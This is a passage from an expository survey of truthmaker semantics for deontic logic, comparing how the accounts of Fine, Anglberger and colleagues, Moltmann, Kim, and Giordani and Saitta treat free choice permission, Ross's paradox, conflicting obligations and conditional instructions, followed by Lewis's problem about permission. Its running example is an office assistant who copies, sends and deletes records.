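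Both versions have drawbacks for a literal-minded assistant. The assistant also opens windows, answers the telephone and walks down the corridor, and the code {□, c, s} permits none of this in the main sense, so limiting the assistant to permitted actions would require a very long code. Letting the assistant do anything weakly permitted requires a much shorter code, but also allows every danger that the manager forgets to exclude.

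### Six test inferences on one code

An inference about permission is invalid if some code makes its premise true and its conclusion false. Four of the first six tests are inferences that a logic of permission should block, and the code {□, c, s} refutes all four. The other two hold for every code, so each needs a general proof.

1. From P(A or B) to P(A): valid. Any action that complies with A also complies with "A or B". If every action of the second kind is part of an ideal action, so is every action that complies with A.

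2. From P(A) to P(A or B): invalid. "Copy" is permitted. But d complies with "copy or delete" and is not part of any ideal action, so "copy or delete" is not permitted.

3. From P(A) to P(A and B): invalid. "Copy" is permitted. Only c ⊔ d complies with "copy and delete", and it is not part of any ideal action.

4. From P(A) to P(B), where A and B are logically equivalent: invalid. "Copy" is permitted, but "copy, or copy and delete" is not, because c ⊔ d complies with it.

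5. From P(A) and P(B) to P(A and B): invalid. "Copy" and "send" are both permitted, but "copy and send" is not, because c ⊔ s is not part of □, c or s.

6. From P(A and B) to P(A): valid, provided that at least one action complies with B. Let a comply with A and b comply with B. Then a ⊔ b complies with "A and B", so it is part of some ideal action. Since a is part of a ⊔ b, it is part of that ideal action too.

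The proviso in test 6 matters because if no action complied with B, none would comply with "A and B" either, and P(A and B) would be true only because there were no actions to check. In the office example, every instruction has at least one action that complies with it, though that action may be impossible, such as c ⊔ c̄.

Fine's condition therefore gives the wanted result on each of the first five tests and the permissive result on the disputed sixth. It needs no special restriction on "or".

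### Repeating an option and refraining from one

P(A) does not even imply P(A and A). Let A be "copy or send", which is permitted under {□, c, s}. Repeating the instruction adds c ⊔ s to the complying actions. Since c ⊔ s is not part of any ideal action, "(copy or send) and (copy or send)" is not permitted.

This can happen whenever there are two ways of doing A. If only one action, c, complies with A, repeating A changes nothing, since c ⊔ c is c.

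The broader clause for "or", under which c ⊔ s also complies with "copy or send", would restore the inference to P(A and A). But under {□, c, s}, "copy" and "send" would each be permitted but "copy or send" would not. Giving up the inference seems better, especially since people rarely repeat an instruction in this way unless they want something done twice.

"Copy or do not copy" is not automatically permitted either. The actions that comply with it are c and c̄, and c̄ is not part of □, c or s. In standard deontic logic, by contrast, any logical truth is permitted, because it is true in every ideal world.

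An assistant who does not copy the record has broken no rule, which is why this result can look wrong. The weak version accounts for this, because c̄ is compatible with □ and refraining from copying is therefore weakly permitted. But the code contains no positive permission to refrain. The manager can grant one by adopting the code {□, c, c̄}, which makes "copy or do not copy" permitted but not "delete or do not delete", although the two are logically equivalent. This also answers Governatori and Rotolo's suspicion that the oddity in such examples comes from permitting a logical truth at all, since someone can sensibly grant a choice about copying without granting one about deletion.

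### Acts that create permissions

A code of conduct specifies which actions are ideal but not where the permissions came from. *An Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Permission and Obligation* (Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher, 2016) begins with the acts that create permissions. The paper assigns each act a sphere of permissions, the set of acts it makes admissible, and a separate sphere of requirements, the set of acts it makes required. In one example, a passenger who checks in at an airport may then proceed to the gate but must keep the luggage close at all times. In another, someone who buys a day ticket for public transport in Munich at eight in the morning may take one underground line at 8:04, another at 8:08, and a suburban train after work.

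When someone performs several acts, the spheres of those acts combine. P(A) is true if every exact truthmaker of A belongs to the sphere of permissions of the acts people have actually performed. Suppose the manager says "you may copy the record", and call this act m. The sphere of m contains only c, so P(C) is true and P(D) is false.

One reason for this approach is to interpret permissions about permissions. To interpret "the manager may permit the assistant to copy", we need to know which acts would make "the assistant may copy" true, not just when it is true. For Anglberger and colleagues, these are the acts whose sphere contains every exact truthmaker of "the assistant copies". If no such act has taken place, the totality of acts performed makes the permission false. Therefore, if nobody has done anything, nothing is permitted. They suggest that anyone who wants permissions that do not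 depend on a particular act can attach them to an empty act that always takes place.

The definition allows an exact truthmaker of a permission to have irrelevant parts. The sphere of a complex act includes everything in the spheres of its parts, so if m makes copying admissible, then so does m ⊔ x, whatever x is. This makes m ⊔ x an exact truthmaker of P(C) even if x is spilling coffee, which conflicts with the paper's own explanation of exactness. The conflict does no harm for simple permissions. But the manager is permitted to permit copying only if all the acts that would permit copying are admissible, and these include permitting copying while shredding the client's file. The account therefore fails Test 3 for permissions to permit, although it passes for ordinary permissions. A stricter definition could avoid this by requiring every part of the act to contribute to the permission.

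For simple permissions, the results match Fine's on tests 1 to 5. Free choice holds because every truthmaker of A is a truthmaker of "A or B". Anglberger and colleagues show that P(A) does not entail P(A and B) by giving a sphere that contains one act but not its combination with another, just as the sphere of m contains c but not c ⊔ d.

Test 6 has a different result because a sphere of permissions need not include the parts of its members. If the manager says "you may copy the record and delete it", the sphere may contain c ⊔ d but neither c nor d. Then "copy and delete" is permitted, while "copy" and "delete" are not. Anglberger and colleagues use such a model for obligation, with the example of a nurse who must give a patient two medicines that heal in combination, although one of them might kill the patient if given alone. The same model works for permission.

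If we required the sphere to include every part of each member, test 6 would hold, and the two accounts would agree about every simple permission. Fine's ideal actions and all their parts form such a sphere. Conversely, any nonempty sphere that includes all parts of its members can serve as a code of conduct that grants the same permissions. So on simple permissions, the two theories differ only over whether permission to do the whole implies permission to do its parts. Not requiring the sphere to include those parts is the more cautious choice, but an assistant who may "copy the record and send it to the client" would then need a further permission merely to copy it.

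### Permissions as objects

Moltmann moves still further from a single code by treating a permission as an object that someone creates by an act of permitting and that can long outlast the act. A permission has satisfiers, the actions that take it up, but no violators, because not taking it up isn't incorrect. An obligation has both. Moltmann supports this view by comparing two English sentences. "Mary has permission to leave" means that somebody gave permission, while "Mary is permitted to leave" can also mean just that nothing prevents her from leaving.

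"The assistant may copy the record" is then true if there is a permission whose content includes copying, meaning that every satisfier of the permission contains an action of copying and every action of copying is part of a satisfier. These are the two requirements for one instruction to entail another, whereas Fine uses only the second.

Together, the two requirements block Ross's inference. A permission to copy does not make "the assistant may copy or delete" true, because deleting is not part of copying. But the requirements also block free choice. Suppose the only permission has c and s as its satisfiers. It makes "the assistant may copy or send" true but not "the assistant may copy", because s contains no copying. Comparing the theory with Fine's, Moltmann notes a related case in which an obligation to work combined with permission to drink and to smoke cannot support "John may drink",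 because John could take up the permission by smoking. A separate permission to drink might support that sentence, but the theory does not guarantee a separate permission to copy when the manager has made only one offer, to copy or send.

Moltmann also treats test 5 unusually, by combining a permission to take an apple and a permission to take a pear into a single permission to take both. In "you may take an apple and you may take a pear, but not both", Moltmann holds that each permission comes with a prohibition on using the other, which prevents them from combining. This describes the fruit example well enough, but it is a risky default for the office, because a manager who grants two permissions on different days may never think to add "but not both". Under Fine's condition, the assistant may do both only if some ideal action includes both.

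Moltmann objects to codes of conduct for two reasons. First, a permission or an offer can license an action regardless of what else is permitted or required, whereas a code combines everything into one set of ideal actions. Second, people understand "Bill is allowed to park the car" without knowing what else Bill may or must do, or even how long he may park.

The objection about understanding is not decisive, because someone can know what it would take for a statement to be true without knowing all the facts that settle whether it is. The objection about locality is stronger. When permissions come from people who may disagree, it is not obvious whose ideal actions belong in the code. A single office with a single policy avoids this difficulty, which is one reason codes suit written rules better than they suit the full range of offers and invitations.

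### States that allow an action

The accounts so far might suggest that exact truthmakers alone produce a logic with free choice. *Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Modal Logics* (Kim 2024) provides a useful comparison. It covers necessity and possibility in general, but some of its examples are moral. In Kim's account, some states ban others, and some allow others. For example, the moral law against killing innocent people bans Jack's killing an innocent person. A state that does not ban an action need not allow it, since the state may have no bearing on the action.

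For Kim, a state makes "possibly A" true if it allows at least one exact truthmaker of A. If we read "possibly" as "it is permitted that", a state that allows only c makes "copy or delete" permitted, because c is an exact truthmaker of "copy or delete". Deleting on its own is still not permitted, so free choice fails.

Kim set out to recover the standard semantics, in which A is possible at a world if A is true at some accessible world. On this account, a possible world either allows or bans every state, so no state is merely left open at a world. Whenever a world allows a state, some accessible world contains that state. Kim proves that, under these conditions, the new semantics validates exactly the same inferences as the standard one. Closure under logical consequence therefore holds again, so P(A) implies P(A or B).

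So exact truthmakers block Ross's inference only if the condition for permission covers all of them. Covering every case is not enough without exactness. The possible-worlds definition of strict permission covers every case, but it wrongly lets us infer permission to copy and delete from permission to copy.

Kim also defends test 6 against an apparent counterexample. Pressing either of two buttons alone gives a pupil an electric shock, while pressing both does nothing. Someone seems to be allowed to press both but not to press one, even though pressing one is part of pressing both. Kim replies that the rules ban pressing one button and not the other, which is not part of pressing both. Similarly, if the manager allows the assistant to copy and delete the record, the action to avoid is deleting without copying, d ⊔ c̄. This is not part of c ⊔ d, so Fine's condition does not permit it. The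 condition does permit "delete", though, and an assistant who relied on that alone could lose the record.

The table compares the four accounts of simple permissions. Its columns cover, in order, Fine's code of conduct, the spheres of Anglberger and colleagues, Moltmann's permission objects and Kim's allowing states.

| Inference | Wanted | Code of conduct | Sphere of permissions | Permission objects | Allowing states |
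|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. P(A or B) to P(A) | valid | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| 2. P(A) to P(A or B) | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid | valid |
| 3. P(A) to P(A and B) | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| 4. P(A) to P(B), for logical equivalents | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid | valid |
| 5. P(A) and P(B) to P(A and B) | invalid | invalid | invalid | valid, unless the permissions exclude each other | invalid |
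| 6. P(A and B) to P(A) | disputed | valid | invalid | valid | valid |

### The axioms for permission

Fine also presents the logic as a formal system, DL, so that someone can derive one permission from another without listing actions. Its principles for permission are:

- P(A or B) is equivalent to P(A) and P(B) together.
- P(A and B) implies P(A).
- If A and B are analytically equivalent, P(A) is equivalent to P(B).

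The principle for "or" contains free choice and its converse. The converse holds because any action that complies with "A or B" complies with A or with B, so if all the actions of both kinds have a place in ideal actions, then so does every action that complies with "A or B". The converse also holds in standard deontic logic, but there it holds because P(A) alone implies P(A or B), an inference that Fine rejects.

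Two instructions are analytically equivalent if each entails the other in Fine's sense. Replacing one with the other is safe because every action that complies with either is then part of an action that complies with the other. Classical equivalence doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the assistant may copy the record, or may send it and delete it. A convex code for this policy is {□, c, s, d, s ⊔ d}. Under this code, "copy, or send and delete" is permitted, but the classically equivalent "(copy or send) and (copy or delete)" is not, because copying and deleting the record (c ⊔ d) complies with it and is not part of any ideal action.

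Fine proves that DL is complete for the semantics, meaning that any formula of the system that is true under every code can be derived from DL's axioms and rules. So if a conclusion about permissions cannot be derived from its premises, some code makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Anglberger and colleagues prove a similar result for their own system. They add a symbol for "has the same exact truthmakers as" and use it to state that P(A or B) has the same truthmakers as "P(A) and P(B)". Their system has no counterpart to the principle that P(A and B) implies P(A), which their verdict on test 6 rules out.

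Unlike most logics, DL is not closed under substitution, so a valid formula can become invalid when we replace a basic sentence throughout it with a longer one. When basic instructions are definite, meaning that exactly one action complies with each, P(C) implies P(C and C) under every code, because c ⊔ c is c. But the inference fails under {□, c, s} when we replace C with "copy or send".

In Anglberger and colleagues' system, a basic sentence may have several exact truthmakers, so this contrast does not arise. In their example, President Obama can refill a pen by opening it and inserting a blue cartridge, or by opening it and inserting a black one. Permission to refill the pen covers both. "Refill the pen and refill the pen" has a further truthmaker, opening the pen and inserting both cartridges, which permission to refill the pen does not cover. A rule writer using DL therefore cannot rely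 on testing a pattern of inference only on instructions with one way of complying, because the pattern may fail when an instruction offers a choice.

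## Adding obligations and conditions

Fine accepts the inference from P(A and B) to P(A), which is test 6. In one of his examples, permission to turn on the gas and light the stove includes permission to turn on the gas. This sounds right, because nobody can light a gas stove without turning on the gas. But some tasks are safe only if the agent finishes them, and it is dangerous to turn on the gas and then walk away.

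Strictly, the cook may turn on the gas but has no permission to turn it on and leave the stove unlit. Let g be turning on the gas, l lighting the stove and l̄ leaving it unlit, and suppose that every ideal action is part of g ⊔ l. Then g is part of an ideal action, but g ⊔ l̄ is not. This is a good answer for a cook who thinks about the whole procedure, but it is less reassuring if the cook checks one action at a time.

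### Moving a record

The same problem arises when the office assistant moves a record by copying it to an archive and then deleting the original. Suppose that an assistant who does both always copies first. The manager says, "You may copy the record and delete it." By test 6, this also permits deleting the record, which could destroy the only copy if the assistant hasn't copied it first.

The manager cannot represent the policy by the code {□, c ⊔ d}, in which the assistant either does nothing in particular or completes the move, because codes must be convex and both c and d lie between □ and c ⊔ d. Adding c and d gives {□, c, d, c ⊔ d}, which makes deletion alone an ideal course of action.

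Changing the permissions cannot solve this problem. Granting more permissions would not make deletion depend on copying, and withdrawing permission to delete would also withdraw permission to copy and delete, again by test 6. The manager instead needs to require that the assistant not delete the record without copying it.

### Stating when something is obligatory

Fine's truth condition for obligation is:

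O(A) is true if every ideal action in the code contains an action that complies with A.

Under the code {□, c, s}, the assistant has no duty to copy, send or delete, because □ contains none of these actions. Under {c ⊔ s}, copying and sending are both obligatory.

O(A) and O(B) together imply O(A and B), because if every ideal action contains an action that complies with A and another that complies with B, it also contains their fusion. The converse holds too. Unlike in standard deontic logic, logical truths are not automatically obligatory. Under the code {c}, the assistant must copy the record but has no duty to settle what happens to the original. "Copy and delete, or copy and not delete" is not obligatory, because c contains neither c ⊔ d nor c ⊔ d̄.

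Obligation is less sensitive than permission to which options a description lists. "Copy" and "copy, or copy and delete" are obligatory under the same codes, since any action that contains c ⊔ d also contains c. This seems right, because a superfluous option does not change what the agent has to do.

This clause lets the manager make the move safe. The following repair applies Fine's semantics to the office and is not one of Fine's own examples. Replace the null action with the omission of deletion, so that the code is {d̄, c ⊔ d}. Convexity adds nothing, because d̄ is not part of c ⊔ d. Then:

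- "Delete" is still permitted, because d is part of c ⊔ d.
- "Delete without copying" is not permitted, because d ⊔ c̄ is not part of either ideal action.
- "Do not delete, or copy" is obligatory, because d̄ complies with it and c ⊔ d contains c, which also complies with it.

P(delete) remains true, so an assistant who looks up each action separately will still find that deletion is allowed. To catch deletion without copying, the assistant has to compare the whole course of action with the code. Six of the eight complete courses contain an ideal action. Four of these leave the record undeleted, and the other two include both copying and deleting. The remaining two, in which the assistant deletes without copying, contain none. Under the earlier code every course contained □, so the same check would have excluded nothing.

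The assistant also has to confirm that the copy succeeded before it deletes the record. If it deletes the record first and the copy has failed, it may be left with only the two unacceptable courses.

The repaired code doesn't positively permit the assistant to copy the record and keep the original, because c ⊔ d̄ is not part of either ideal action. Doing so is only weakly permitted, since it is compatible with d̄. A manager who wants to positively permit it can add c ⊔ d̄ to the code without changing any of the three results above.

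### Ross's letter again

Test 7 is whether O(A) implies O(A or B). Under Fine's clause it does, because any action that complies with A also complies with "A or B". If posting the letter is obligatory, so is posting it or burning it.

The clause does not give permission to choose between the two. Let the code be {p}, where p is posting the letter. Burning it (b) is not part of p, so "post or burn" is obligatory but not permitted. We can define a stronger notion, free-choice obligation, on which A must be both obligatory and permitted. Under this code, posting the letter is a free-choice obligation but posting or burning it is not, so test 7 is invalid for free-choice obligation.

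This accounts for both reactions to Ross's case. People who call the conclusion true but misleading have the plain clause in mind, and people who call it false hear an offer of two acceptable options. The two conditions are also Fine's conditions for one instruction to entail another, with the code in place of the first instruction, so a free-choice obligation is an instruction that the code entails.

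However, free-choice obligation does not explain every case. Suppose Ralph ought to pay back a loan and may go to the movies. Let r be repaying the loan and m going to the movies, so the code is {r, r ⊔ m}. "Repay the loan or go to the movies" is obligatory, because every ideal action contains r. It is also permitted, because r and m are both parts of r ⊔ m. It therefore counts as a free-choice obligation, but it still sounds wrong to conclude that Ralph ought to repay the loan or go to the movies.

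We could exclude such cases by requiring that, for each option, some ideal action contains that option and no other. Ralph's case fails this requirement because every ideal action that includes the movies also includes repayment. "Copy or send" meets it under the code {c, s}, where either action is enough.

### Duties that do not imply permissions

Test 8, the inference from O(A) to P(A), fails under the plain clause. Suppose again that the assistant can copy the record to the office server (c₁) or to a memory stick (c₂), and that the code is {c₁}. Copying is obligatory, because the only ideal action contains a way of copying. But copying is not permitted, because permission would have to cover every way of copying, and c₂ is not part of that action.

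The result sounds paradoxical only if we read P as the absence of a prohibition. The inference is valid if A is definite, because the one action that complies with A is then part of every ideal action, and the code contains at least one ideal action. It is also valid for free-choice obligation, which includes permission by definition.

A manager's order therefore does not necessarily imply the corresponding permission. "Copy the record" may be a sensible order even when "you may copy the record" is too broad a permission, because an assistant can fulfill the order in the one acceptable way.

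### How obligations and permissions interact

Fine's system DL has axioms for each operator and further ones, the mixture axioms, that connect them. The truth conditions show what kind of connection to expect. For example:

- If A is definite, O(A) and P(B) together imply P(A and B).
- If B is definite, O(A or B) implies that O(A) or P(B) is true.

To prove the first, take any action b that complies with B. Since B is permitted, b is part of some ideal action. Since A is obligatory, that ideal action also contains a, the only action that complies with A. It therefore contains a ⊔ b. So if the assistant must copy the record and may send it, the assistant may do both. Two permissions do not combine this way, as test 5 showed, because the actions they permit may be parts of different ideal actions.

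The restriction to definite instructions is necessary. Suppose the code is {c₁, c₂ ⊔ s}, so that the assistant either copies the record to the server or copies it to a memory stick and sends it. "Copy" is obligatory and "send" is permitted, but "copy and send" is not permitted, because c₁ ⊔ s is not part of either ideal action.

For the second principle, suppose that A is not obligatory. Then some ideal action contains nothing that complies with A. Since "A or B" is obligatory, this action must contain the only action that complies with B, so B is permitted. For example, an assistant who must copy or send the record but has no permission to send it is obliged to copy it.

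The same kind of reasoning helps with the move. Suppose the assistant knows only that deletion is permitted and that "do not delete, or copy" is obligatory. Deletion is part of some ideal action, and that action must contain either d̄ or c. If the action can be performed, it cannot contain both d and d̄, so it contains c. The assistant can therefore infer, without seeing the code, that copying and deleting is permitted.

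In standard deontic logic, P(A) is equivalent to "not O(not A)", and O(A) to "not P(not A)". Neither equivalence holds here. Under {□, c, s}, the assistant has no duty to refrain from deleting the record, yet deletion is not permitted. Refraining from copying is not permitted either, yet copying is not obligatory. The code therefore has to state both what it requires and what it allows, because neither can be inferred from what it leaves out.

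Half of the first equivalence survives if every ideal action is possible. Suppose that A is permitted and at least one action complies with it. That action is part of some ideal action. If "not A" were obligatory, the same ideal action would also contain something that contravenes A, so nobody could perform it. P(A) therefore excludes O(not A). One of Governatori and Rotolo's worries about giving up replacement of equivalents is that an obligation to send the record could then coexist with a permission not to send it. The requirement that ideal actions be possible rules out that combination without relying on replacement.

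### When obligations conflict

Suppose one manager orders the assistant to copy and send the record, while another orders the assistant not to send it. Standard deontic logic does not allow obligations to conflict, so it cannot describe this case consistently. Even without the axiom that forbids conflicts, one conflict makes everything obligatory. "If the assistant sends the record, then if the assistant does not send it, the assistant deletes it" is a theorem of propositional logic, so it is obligatory. Given a duty to send and a duty not to send, two applications of the first principle for obligation yield a duty to delete. The same argument works for any other action in place of deleting.

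Fine's semantics avoids this by allowing inconsistent ideal actions. The code for the two managers is {c ⊔ s ⊔ s̄}. Sending and not sending are both obligatory, but deletion is not, because d is not part of the ideal action. Copying remains obligatory despite the conflict. An inconsistent action still has particular parts, whereas possible-worlds semantics has no world where the assistant both sends and does not send the record.

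The assistant cannot use the code to resolve the conflict, because nobody can perform the code's only ideal action. Permission is also a poor guide. Sending, not sending, and doing both are all permitted in Fine's main sense, because each is part of the ideal action. Not even copying is weakly permitted, because nothing is compatible with an impossible action. The semantics limits the conflict's effect on other obligations, but someone still has to decide which order takes priority.

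Conflicts also put pressure on a useful pattern of reasoning called deontic disjunctive syllogism. If the assistant must copy or send the record, and must not send it, it seems to follow that the assistant must copy it. Combined with test 7, this pattern brings the explosion back:

1. O(S) implies O(S or D). (Test 7.)
2. O(S or D) and O(not S) imply O(D). (Deontic disjunctive syllogism.)
3. O(S) and O(not S) imply O(D). (Lines 1 and 2.)

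Fine's plain clause accepts line 1, so line 2 has to fail, and it does under the code for the two managers. The ideal action there contains s, and so complies with "send or delete", but it also contains s̄ and does not contain d. If every ideal action is possible, line 2 is valid, because an action that contains s̄ cannot also contain s and so must contain d. The assistant can therefore rely on deontic disjunctive syllogism as long as the orders are consistent. The second mixed principle above is safer, since it uses the absence of a permission instead of a prohibition and holds even when orders conflict.

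Anglberger and Korbmacher (2020) also address deontic disjunctive syllogism in *Truthmakers and Normative Conflicts*. Building on Fine, they develop a truthmaker semantics for BDL, a deontic logic by Lou Goble that tolerates conflicting obligations. The semantics is sound and complete for BDL, so it validates exactly the inferences that can be derived in Goble's system. Truthmakers can therefore interpret a logic that allows conflicting obligations, as well as the logic of a single coherent code.

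### Conditional instructions

*Compliance and Command III* (Fine 2024) extends truthmaker semantics to conditional instructions such as "If you delete the record, copy it," which a manager would be more likely to say than "Do not delete the record, or copy it." Fine aims to regiment such instructions, not to describe ordinary speech. He imagines giving a robot information in statements and instructions in imperatives, from which the robot has to work out what to do.

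Fine shows that a conditional instruction contains more information than a list of which actions comply with it in each situation. One instruction is "Either take an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it is sunny, or wear a coat if it rains and a hat if it is sunny." A second is the same, but with the parasol and the hat swapped. In rain, an umbrella or a coat complies with either instruction, and in sunshine a parasol or a hat does. But the instructions require different preparations, because someone who packs only an umbrella and a parasol is ready to follow the first but not the second.

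Complying with a conditional instruction therefore takes a plan, which assigns an action to every situation. A plan for "Take an umbrella if it rains" assigns taking an umbrella to the situation in which it rains and, where nothing further applies, the null action to other situations. One plan is part of another if, in every situation, the action it assigns is part of the action the other assigns. Plans can thus combine as actions do, and the earlier clauses for "and" and "or" apply to them too. An unconditional instruction becomes a plan to do something in the null situation, where no particular condition holds.

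Fine wants every instruction, however complex, to be equivalent to a list of alternative plans, so that an agent can see what to do in each case. This supports two rules. Import–Export makes "If it rains, then if there is no wind, take an umbrella" equivalent to "If it rains and there is no wind, take an umbrella." Simplification makes "If it rains or is cold, wear a coat" equivalent to "If it rains, wear a coat, and if it is cold, wear a coat."

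Simplification leads to unwanted inferences if logically equivalent conditions are interchangeable. Someone may sensibly say "If it rains, take an umbrella" without wanting anyone to take one when there is also a strong wind. But "it rains" is logically equivalent to "it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind". If we replace the first with the second and apply Simplification, we get "If it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella." This has the same form as the earlier argument from copying to copying and deleting, with Simplification in place of free choice. Fine blocks it in the same way, by distinguishing the two conditions even though they are true in the same worlds.

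Repeating a condition can change which plans comply with an instruction. Simplification turns "If it rains or it rains, take an umbrella or wear a coat" into two copies of "If it rains, take an umbrella or wear a coat." A plan to use both the umbrella and the coat complies with the two copies, because the umbrella could satisfy one and the coat the other, but it does not comply with the single instruction. Fine therefore counts how many times a situation makes a condition true. Rain makes "it rains" true once and "it rains or it rains" true twice.

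The conditionals are defeasible, so "If you delete the record, copy it" allows exceptions. Suppose that a client has a legal right to have every copy erased. The manager can give the general instruction without implying "If you delete the record and the client has demanded erasure, copy it." A code that makes "do not delete, or copy" obligatory allows no such exception, because every ideal action must comply with it. Fine suggests reading the condition of a defeasible instruction as all the relevant information that the agent has. An assistant who knows about the client's demand therefore cannot simply apply the general instruction, while one who does not know about it will make the copy.

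### Instructions about the agent's own actions

The condition in "If you delete the record, copy it" is itself something the assistant does, so the theory has to relate "you delete the record" to "delete the record". Fine lets the same actions make the statement true and comply with the instruction. The match is less exact for negative sentences. In one example, someone told not to shut a door races to shut it, trips, and leaves it open. That person has not shut the door, but has not complied either, because complying seems to require refraining. Fine is inclined to count only refraining as making "you do not shut the door" true, assuming that such accidents do not normally happen. In an office where deletions often fail because of server errors, the rule writer may need to treat failed attempts as a separate case.

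James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer raises another difficulty. An instruction to kill gently if one kills seems to contain an instruction to kill if one kills, because killing gently includes killing. Fine accepts this and holds that every instruction has "do X if you do X" as a consequence. The consequence is harmless because someone who is doing X already satisfies it. Similarly, "If you delete the record, delete it securely" contains "If you delete the record, delete it", which gives the assistant no reason to delete anything. Fine does not claim that people ordinarily understand such conditionals this way.

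Fine's Follow-Through condition requires a plan to assign the same action before and after the agent has carried out part of it. If a plan assigns c ⊔ d in the null situation, it must also assign c ⊔ d once the assistant has copied the record, so the assistant must still delete it. If the assistant has only deleted the record, the plan still requires a copy. In Fine's example, a plan prescribes turning on a stove and, once the agent has turned it on, lighting it. Follow-Through then requires the plan to prescribe both actions from the start. Permission to do the whole task does not commit the agent to finishing it.

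*Compliance and Command III* is mainly about when two instructions have the same content. Fine leaves two topics for a fourth part of the series. The first is the inference from "the assistant deletes the record" and "if the assistant deletes the record, copy it" to "copy it". The second is conditional obligation and permission, so plans alone do not yet give a truth condition for "If the client agrees, you may send the record."

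### Reasons and the norms behind them

Codes and plans describe what an agent should do, but not why. Giordani and Saitta (2025), in *A Truthmaker Semantics for Reason-Based Conditionals*, derive obligations from reasons, which come from norms. A norm justifies the necessity of an action if some condition holds. A reason is a fact that triggers a norm by meeting its condition. Suppose the office has a norm that the assistant must delete a record if the client requests it. The client's request is then a reason to delete the record, and without a request the norm supplies no reason.

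Reasons can conflict even when each norm is sensible. A second norm might require the assistant to keep any record that is under investigation. If the client requests deletion during an investigation, the request is a reason to delete the record and the investigation is a reason to keep it. *Compliance and Command II* can represent two unresolved duties of this kind only by putting both into the ideal actions. Giordani and Saitta instead treat the incompatibility as one between reasons, and ask which principles would derive consistent obligations from them. Their approach continues Giordani's earlier *Reason-based Deontic Logic*, which aims to allow conflicts between reasons while avoiding conflicts between obligations. It has the advantage of showing a rule writer which norms and facts produced the conflict.

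Making norms explicit does not by itself block the unwanted inferences about permission. In Giordani and Saitta (2026), *A Norm-based Truthmaker Semantics for Modal Logic*, norms are the truthmakers of statements about what is necessary, including what is legally obligatory. A norm necessitates A if A is true in all the worlds that comply with the norm, and permits A if A is true in at least one of them. Free choice therefore fails, as it does in standard deontic logic.

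This norm-based semantics handles conflicts by giving up the rule that obligations combine, whereas Fine keeps that rule and gives up closure under classical consequence. If one norm necessitates sending the record and another necessitates not sending it, both obligations hold. But there need not be a single norm that necessitates doing both, so the two obligations do not combine into an impossible one, and deletion does not become obligatory. The norm-based semantics keeps closure, including Ross's inference.

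None of this determines which reason should take priority when a client requests deletion during an investigation. Saitta's *Deontic Logic in a Reason-Based Semantics* (2026) presents a logic that is meant to stay the same whatever procedure an agent uses to deliberate, then adapts the account to a procedure that ranks reasons by priority. An office that ranked investigations above clients' requests could tell the assistant to keep the record until the investigation ends.

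## Changing a permission after it has been given

A manager who has forbidden an assistant to copy client records may later permit it. The new permission has to cancel that ban, but the manager presumably wants other bans, such as the one on deleting records, to stay in force. Usually nobody says which bans remain. David Lewis, in *A Problem about Permission* (1979), looked for a general principle that would settle this and did not find one.

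### A game of commands and permissions

Lewis describes a game between a master and a slave, here called the worker. At any time, some possible worlds are permissible, and Lewis calls the set of these worlds the sphere of permissibility. The worker tries to keep the actual world inside it. The accessible worlds are those that share the actual world's history so far but may differ in what happens next. Commands and permissions have the truth conditions of O and P in standard deontic logic, with the worlds that are both accessible and permissible as the ideal ones.

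What the master says also changes the sphere. At the start, every world is permissible. If the master then utters a command or permission that would otherwise be false, the sphere changes to make it true, if possible.

The command "Carry rocks all day" removes only the permitted worlds where the worker does not carry rocks all day. If there were only commands, the worker could keep a list of them and obey everything on it. But a permission can partly undo several commands without fully undoing any of them, so the worker can't always update the list by just crossing commands off.

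The obvious rule for permissions, which makes every world where the permitted thing happens permissible, allows too much. Suppose a worker has orders to carry rocks every day and never to drink the master's wine. On Thursday, the master says the worker may do no work on Friday. In some worlds where the worker does no work on Friday, the worker also takes Saturday off, and in others the worker spends Friday drinking the master's wine. The rule would make all of these worlds permissible, which is clearly not what the master meant.

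Lewis thinks the rule is still partly right. The new sphere should keep every world that was already permissible and add only worlds where the worker has Friday off, including at least one that is accessible. The problem is to say which of these Friday-off worlds to add.

### Five rules that do not settle it

Lewis considers five answers:

1. Add no more worlds than necessary. One world with Friday off is enough to make the permission true, so this rule would leave the worker only one way to spend the holiday, down to the timing of each breath. Yablo (2011), in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, adds that the one world might be a world where the worker takes Saturday off too.

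2. Add the worlds most similar to those already permissible. The holiday most like a day of carrying rocks may be a day of lifting weights in the gym, but surely other holidays are allowed. A different measure of similarity might select the right worlds, but finding that measure is the original problem again.

3. Add the worlds that were closest to being permissible. Missing both Friday and Saturday was further from permissible than missing Friday alone, so Saturday off stays forbidden. Lewis thinks this may be correct, but the ranking must itself change as the master speaks, and we would need a rule for that. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, also from 1979, Lewis notes that the master might even make statements about the ranking, and that requiring them to come out true does not determine how it changes. Starr (2016), in *Expressing permission*, develops a related idea, on which permissions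 update an ordering of preferences.

4. Add the worlds that serve the master's purposes. A worker who knows those purposes could ignore the master's words and simply serve them. A worker who does not know them cannot work out what has become permissible. Perhaps the worker knows just enough to apply the rule and still needs guidance, but Lewis doubts that the game works only when this balance holds.

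5. Describe the sphere by a list of requirements, and strike out those that conflict with the permission. This works if the list has a separate entry for each day's work and one for the wine. But "carry rocks every morning" and "carry rocks every afternoon" describe the same work, and both conflict with a free Friday. Striking out both frees Saturday as well. Another equivalent list says, for each day, "carry rocks or drink the wine", and then adds "never drink the wine". Here the entry for Friday and the ban on wine conflict with the permission only jointly, and striking out the ban would let the worker spend the weekend drinking.

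Lewis also doubts that every case has a clear answer. In an example from Thomas Cornides, someone may play only after doing homework, and may watch television only if they play. They then receive permission to watch television without doing their homework. Lewis thinks that even if we knew everything relevant about the people and their reasons, it might remain unclear whether they may also watch television without playing. If so, no rule can be both completely definite and clearly correct.

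Parsons (2013), in *Permissives and Epistemic Modals*, concludes that a permission does not expand the sphere of permissibility. On this account, telling a worker to work every day and then permitting a day off is a kind of contradiction. People resolve it by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and continuing from there, which cancels the whole order. The worker still infers that other days, such as Saturday, are working days, because a master who meant to free more days would have said so.

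This is a plausible account of how people repair a conversation, and Parsons accepts that they have no general procedure for choosing which point to return to. It is less helpful for a written policy, because readers may be unable to ask what the author meant, and they would have to infer from the author's silence that each remaining duty had survived a revision.

### Cancelling a command cleanly

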